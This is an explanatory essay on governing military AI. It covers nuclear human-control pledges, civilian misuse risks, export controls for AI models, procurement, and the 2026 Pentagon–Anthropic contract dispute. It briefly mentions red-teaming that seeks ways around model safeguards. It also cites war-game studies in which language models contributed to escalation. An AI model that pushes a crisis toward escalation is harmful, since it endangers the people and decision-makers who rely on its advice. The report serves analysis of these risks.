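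A message could stop this escalation, but only if the ally admitted its mistake quickly and Russia believed it. Boulanin and colleagues propose that each state name a contact point for military AI, and that states announce exercises, tests and seabed exploration that others might mistake for a threat. States could also work together on technology to identify friendly underwater vehicles.

Other measures would make states more open about their plans. Governments could publish their policies on military AI and their guidance on testing, as the United States has done in part with its directive on autonomous weapons. They could also explain how AI fits into their nuclear modernisation and how people control the software in early-warning systems. Outsiders could not confirm most of this information, but officials and legislators could hold their own government to a published policy.

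The study ends with four recommendations, which states can follow in sequence or at the same time:

- raise awareness, so that governments, companies and researchers share a vocabulary and a realistic view of the risks;
- increase transparency about AI strategies, military doctrine and nuclear modernisation;
- work together on shared problems such as AI safety, and on uses of AI that benefit everyone, including the verification of arms control;
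- discuss and agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces.

SIPRI's research favours starting with unofficial talks among researchers, then holding meetings that include officials, and only then moving to negotiations between governments. This is realistic given how little states had said about the subject, but it leaves binding limits to the stage that depends most on good relations.

### What nuclear-armed states have pledged

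Since 2020 some states have made political statements about human control. In March 2025, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan found in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no governance framework dealt specifically with AI in nuclear forces. States had addressed the subject only within wider initiatives and had focused on keeping a "human in the loop". Three texts contain the main commitments.

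| Text | Nuclear-armed states | What stays under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul, 2024 | France, Pakistan, United Kingdom, United States | The same |
| Statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | China, United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

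Together these texts cover five of the nine nuclear-armed states, and SIPRI likewise counted "just over half" in 2025. In October 2025, Su, Wan and colleagues reported in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that India, Israel, North Korea and Russia had not taken a clear official position.

Russia was reportedly reluctant to discuss a joint commitment with the other four nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. But the commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the military had not yet fully studied the technology. This is a judgement about the state of AI, and Russia could revise it as the technology improves.

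Some resistance has come from states without nuclear weapons. In February 2023 the United States included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in a draft political declaration on military AI, but removed it before opening the declaration to other states that November. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states feared that the principle might appear to legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2024 avoided this difficulty by dealing with military AI in general, and it supports human judgement and control over the use of force.

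### What human control leaves open

The pledges clearly rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Their effect on other uses of AI depends on the wording. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use the weapons. The 2022 text also covers actions critical to "informing" that decision, which could include early warning and intelligence. But it does not specify which actions are critical or what a person must do to control them. A government could let AI analyse all its satellite data and still claim to comply because an officer reads the result.

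That officer might approve the software's conclusion without questioning it. Su and colleagues quote critics who call such commitments "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states add benchmarks and oversight. This criticism seems too harsh for the launch decision, where even a general pledge makes a fully automatic system harder to justify. It is fairer for early warning, where a person can remain formally in control of a decision that the software has largely determined.

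A lack of time may limit human control even more than the wording does. In May 2025, during a conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan has endorsed human control, but nobody can consult several intelligence sources in 45 seconds. The short time also gives Pakistan a strong reason to use AI for faster warning. According to SIPRI (2025), pressure for faster reactions may increase the risk of miscalculation.

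Leaders benefit from faster warning only if they use the extra minutes to check whether the warning is correct. A state with a launch-on-warning policy may use them to prepare its own strike. Su and colleagues found that states were holding on to such policies more firmly, but knew of no direct link yet between AI and the early-warning systems these policies rely on.

Developers of AI decision support have very few past nuclear crises on which to train a system, so they may turn to large language models, which learn from text. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which such models contributed to escalation. These results are a reason for caution about asking a model for advice in a crisis, although they do not show how a real government would use that advice.

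The pledges also leave out conventional weapons that can threaten nuclear forces. In 2024 and 2025 Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so even a promise by all nine nuclear-armed states would not have applied to these attacks.

It is hard to tell how much nuclear systems already use AI. In *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Chernavskikh (2024) considered its possible uses in early warning, intelligence, and command and control. SIPRI's summary of the paper lists unreliable output among the factors that could slow adoption. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi describes AI as increasingly part of nuclear command systems despite broad agreement on keeping a human in the loop. Both may be right, since a state can adopt AI for data analysis long before it trusts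 AI with tasks closer to a launch.

### Limits beyond the launch decision

In March 2025 Su and colleagues proposed a two-tier approach. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then identify the systems in which advanced AI worries them most and set technical red lines for each, which they could revise as AI changes. This would begin to clarify what "informing" a decision means. It would also require states to discuss systems they keep secret even from most of their own officials. States that feel weaker than their rivals may not want to give up a possible advantage.

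The October report suggested a more specific step, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban would apply to the vehicle that carries the warhead, whereas the 2020 proposal concerned the decision to launch. Su and colleagues believed that no such system was in operation, but Russia was allegedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. They reasoned that states would find it easier to prohibit these weapons before deploying them.

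Negotiators would have to define how the banned drones differ from ballistic missiles, which also fly without human guidance after launch. The difference could perhaps be a drone's ability to choose its own route or wait for a target. To prevent evasion, Su and colleagues would consider extending the ban to every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, but this would also affect conventional drones, which many armed forces want.

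States could regulate behaviour instead. In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships and aircraft at sea, and in 1989 they added an agreement on dangerous military activities. Su and colleagues suggest similar procedures for AI-enabled systems, especially under water, where encounters could threaten the submarines that states depend on for retaliation. Such rules address the Murmansk scenario more directly than a pledge about launch decisions, and other states can observe at least some of the conduct they cover.

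The report also recommends that each state declare how it uses AI in its nuclear forces, and that states set up hotlines for incidents involving AI. It describes the hotlines as particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. A hotline could help early in a crisis, when one side has lost a drone or seen a suspicious video, but it would do little in the 45 seconds before a missile lands.

No existing forum suits all these proposals. The NPT process leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and talks among the five recognised nuclear powers stalled after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March, Su and colleagues thought a separate forum on AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable, but by October they considered it unrealistic. They recommended preparing for more formal talks through the REAIM summits and an informal US-led initiative on nuclear disarmament that includes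 states inside and outside the NPT.

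## Responsible innovation and export controls for civilian AI

Governments negotiate in forums such as REAIM, but before an armed force adopts an AI product, the company or university that developed it, often for civilian use, has already decided much about what it can do and who can obtain it. Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards (2020) explored whether action at this earlier stage could serve the aims of arms control in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security*.

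Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards considered how responsible innovation could reduce the humanitarian and strategic risks that may come from the development, spread and military use of AI. Responsible innovation refers to the practices by which researchers and companies foresee, assess and reduce the harm their technology could do. In 2018 the UN Secretary-General identified it as a way for universities, companies and governments to work on the risks of new technologies. The three researchers recommended involving universities and companies through existing responsible-AI initiatives and the systems for complying with export controls.

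Suppose a robotics researcher has written an algorithm that lets a swarm of drones search for earthquake survivors. She first considers what else it could do and realises that an army could use it to search for targets. She then estimates how likely this is and how much harm it could cause, and uses those estimates to decide what to release. She might publish the method without the code, release a version that handles only a few drones, or share the full version only with partners she trusts.

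Developers of civilian AI can practise responsible innovation without a legal definition of military AI or the consent of a rival government, which avoids two of the main obstacles to a treaty. But they bind only themselves, and an army can pay someone else to write an algorithm they refuse to write.

### Misuse, accidents and structural change

In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) examined how far companies and universities have adopted such practices. Between 2022 and 2025 they consulted more than 200 experts through panel discussions, company roundtables, and meetings with students and professors. They sort the risks of civilian AI by cause.

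Misuse means deliberately using a technology in a way its creators did not intend and would consider harmful. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 election campaign, for example, a fake recording seemed to capture the pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud. He lost, although researchers still debate whether the recording decided the result.

Accidents can happen without any such intention, either because a system fails or because it works as designed and still causes harm. Social media companies, for example, designed algorithms to show people content they would like, and the algorithms did this so well that they also deepened political divisions.

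Structural risks come from how AI's progress affects whole societies and relations between states. Hostile groups can use powerful models that developers release openly, but keeping the models closed may lead states that feel left behind to seek other military capabilities that make their region less stable.

Boulanin and colleagues believe that responsible innovation could prevent or reduce most of these risks. Their claim is most convincing for misuse and accidents, where a developer can change the product. A structural risk usually results from the combined actions of many companies and governments, and a company that holds back a model may leave the market to a competitor.

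In one exercise, a small group of experts rated their concern about different kinds of misuse from 0 to 5. Fourteen of 15 rated political misuse, such as surveillance and deception, at 5, and nine of 15 did the same for cyberattacks. Only one of 14 gave a 5 to physical attacks, which arms control has traditionally tried to limit, though nine others gave a 4. AI researchers tended to worry that models would spread the knowledge needed for biological weapons, but biosecurity experts pointed out that an attacker would still need money, skill and intent.

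### What a company can control

Large AI companies look for dangerous abilities in their models in two main ways. In benchmarking, they ask a model a fixed set of questions, for example about chemical weapons, and score its answers. In red-teaming, experts or another AI system try to get harmful output from the model and find ways around its safeguards. The companies then filter what the model learns and produces, restrict who can use it, and monitor users for misuse.

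Several companies told Boulanin and colleagues that they had detected or quickly stopped many forms of misuse but could not foresee them all. When OpenAI tested two of its early language models, it looked mainly for malware and misleading political content. It did not expect people to use the models for racist role-play or spam about a dubious medical product.

Such measures work best when the company keeps control of its product, which the drone maker DJI cannot do. DJI leads the commercial drone market and has stated that it opposes any use of its products as weapons, but fighters have used its drones on a massive scale in many conflicts, including the war in Ukraine. Software that helps a photographer follow a cyclist can also help a soldier follow a person. An AI company can close the account of someone who misuses a chatbot on its servers, but a policy statement has no effect on a drone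 that a soldier has already bought or on a model that people can download and run on their own computers.

Manufacturers can build some limits on use into their products. Geofencing software can keep a drone out of protected areas, and Boston Dynamics has developed methods to detect when someone has armed one of its robot dogs. But armies modify the commercial technology they buy, as Ukraine's has done extensively.

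Ukraine's use of these products in its own defence has also made several European governments less concerned about turning civilian technology into weapons. Germany, for example, began to reconsider the clauses that keep some of its universities out of military research. DJI objects to all combat use of its drones, but these governments seem to judge such use by who is fighting and why. A company that wants to prevent "misuse" therefore has to define it without much help from governments.

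### Why company policies are not enough

Most of the largest AI companies have published safety frameworks, and they can pay for teams to work on these risks. Small and medium-sized firms, which make up the largest part of Europe's AI industry, told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. They had few resources for such work and asked for simple tools, such as checklists and basic customer screening. Large universities often have a board that can advise on misuse, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves, and their careers depend more on publishing than on being cautious.

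Even a well-staffed company may change its approach. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, competitors including Google reportedly released their own products sooner. Many of OpenAI's safety staff left because they disagreed with the company about how carefully it was assessing risks.

Boulanin and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. All companies would benefit if everyone took care, but each one gains by releasing its product first. They conclude that practice is improving unevenly and that self-governance will not be enough. They want governments to coordinate minimum standards, support independent testing and help small firms. Their evidence may understate the problem, because firms with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to attend the roundtable.

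The G7's code of conduct for advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice are both voluntary. Developers can use the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Neither code explains in detail which risks to prioritise or how to measure them. Large AI companies generally prefer voluntary commitments and warn that strict regulation would favour competitors in countries with weaker rules. That concern is equally a reason for international rules, but the companies also doubt that a UN process could keep up with the technology.

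### Testing one export against the rules

Governments can already control the spread of civilian technology through binding export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. National lists set out which items need a licence, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states, provides the main international model for controls on military items.

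In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann, a co-author of the 2020 report, explained how these lists apply to AI. They cover "technology", meaning specific information such as designs or technical data, if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance or functions. They also cover software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. An algorithm, training dataset or trained model could fall into either category.

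Suppose a company wants to help a foreign arms manufacturer build a guided weapon that recognises tanks and is on the control list. The company plans to send a general image-recognition algorithm, thermal images in which analysts have labelled the tanks, and a model it has trained on those images.

The algorithm probably needs no export licence. The weapon may depend on it, but so do medical scanners and car cameras, and Brockmann considers most basic algorithms too widely useful to count as "required". If its developers wrote it for general use, it was not specially designed for a weapon either.

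The images are harder to classify. Raw landscape photographs would show little about their purpose, but selecting and labelling them makes it clearer. If the weapon cannot reach its controlled performance without these particular images, they could be "required" technology. The software test fits a program better than a collection of images, but the labels are good evidence of what the company designed its model to do.

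The trained model is the most likely of the three to need a licence. The company made it to give a listed weapon a particular function, so it is probably "specially designed" software. Its weights, the numerical values that store what a model has learned, could also be "required" technology. An off-the-shelf model that recognises all kinds of vehicles might stay outside the controls until someone adapted it for the weapon, though some states interpret the tests more strictly than others. Many arms producers make the licensing decision easier by commissioning their own data, which leaves little doubt about the data's purpose.

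Publication could change the result for all three items. Export controls generally exempt basic scientific research and any software or information in the public domain. If the tank model were already free for anyone to download, sending it to the manufacturer would generally need no licence, although publication would have spread it much further than a single sale. The exemption protects science and trade, but it also means that much depends on what the developer decides to publish.

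"Catch-all" controls can require a licence for unlisted software or technology meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. They could cover even the general algorithm if the company had kept it private.

Officials also have to detect transfers. Customs officers can inspect physical goods, but the company can email the model or let the manufacturer's engineers download it from a server. Investigators may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Brockmann adds that some researchers and companies may not realise that they are exporters. Detecting transfers resembles the verification problem in arms control, although a government has far more power to inspect a company on its own territory than to inspect a rival's army.

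### No agreed reason to refuse

Once officials know that an export needs a licence, they must decide whether to grant it. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, existing agreements give clear guidance on when to refuse. For conventional arms, the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty sets criteria meant to reduce the risk of grave violations of human rights and humanitarian law. But Brockmann notes that states have never agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to need especially strict controls. One state might approve the tank model for a weapon that fires without human intervention while another refuses, and neither would be breaking a shared norm on such weapons.

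Brockmann suggests that states publish guidance on how they apply the two tests and add sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to the lists. This would help companies know when to apply for a licence. He also wants states to specify which uses should trigger controls, and gives fully autonomous weapons as a possible example. Specifying uses will be harder because it raises the same disagreement that has held up the CCW talks.

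### The buyer's lever

Armed forces can also set limits on AI when they buy it. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a government can use a purchase to turn its general commitments into requirements for the supplier. For instance, if an army has promised that its AI will be "reliable", its contract for the tank model could limit how often the model may mistake a civilian lorry for a tank, and require a test on images the supplier has never seen.

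Goussac and Boulanin derive three duties for buyers from existing law and policy. Buyers should ask whether they need AI for the task, be able to test a supplier's claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. Goussac and Boulanin also recommend that governments publish what they expect, so that suppliers can design for it from the start.

These duties take time, and armed forces want new technology quickly. The US Air Force's F-35 programme took from the mid-1990s to 2011 to deliver its first aircraft, whereas companies develop AI products in weeks or months. In 2023 the Pentagon's Replicator initiative set out to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. Ukrainian units can choose from more than 1,000 products on the online marketplace Brave1. The products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of how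 it works are public.

Frequent updates also complicate the legal reviews required by Article 36. States must review a "new" weapon, but the treaty does not define "new", and a model may change many times after an army first buys it.

Goussac and Boulanin see faster procurement as an opportunity, because a buyer that works closely with its supplier can ask more questions, and a contract with several stages offers several chances to stop. But they found it difficult to establish how states apply their commitments in these faster processes, so the benefits are still largely unproven. Procurement has an advantage over a treaty because a government can begin with its next contract, but it works as a limit only if the government wants one.

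### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

SIPRI and Canada's defence department presented the procurement report at the CCW talks in Geneva on 3 March 2026. On the same day, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared that using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, created a significant supply-chain risk. Anthropic, the supplier, wanted to keep limits on military use that the buyer wanted to remove. SIPRI had already published its reports on responsible innovation and procurement, so the comparison drawn here is not SIPRI's.

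Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, based on the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. The Pentagon then ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

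The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. There is also a democratic argument for the government's position, which is that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how armed forces act within the law.

Anthropic argues that the Pentagon's interpretation of the law would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company also says Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises its broader warning that US companies could be punished for refusing the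 Pentagon's demands.

The courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for its view of the risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged on 20 November that the full court probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

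States still disagree about how much human judgement the law requires in an attack, so "any lawful use" is a less neutral standard than it may sound. The term would leave that question to the Pentagon, whereas Anthropic answered part of it in advance in its contract. Neither position is a shared norm, because the dispute is between one company and one government that wants to replace the company's contract.

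DJI's policy was weak because the company lost control of its drones after selling them. Anthropic had more influence over its product, and the government treated that influence as a reason to exclude it. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink hoped that governments would stop companies from undercutting one another on safety. Instead, a government used its buying power to demand fewer limits. If the ruling stands, other suppliers will know that they could lose the Pentagon's business if they keep similar limits.
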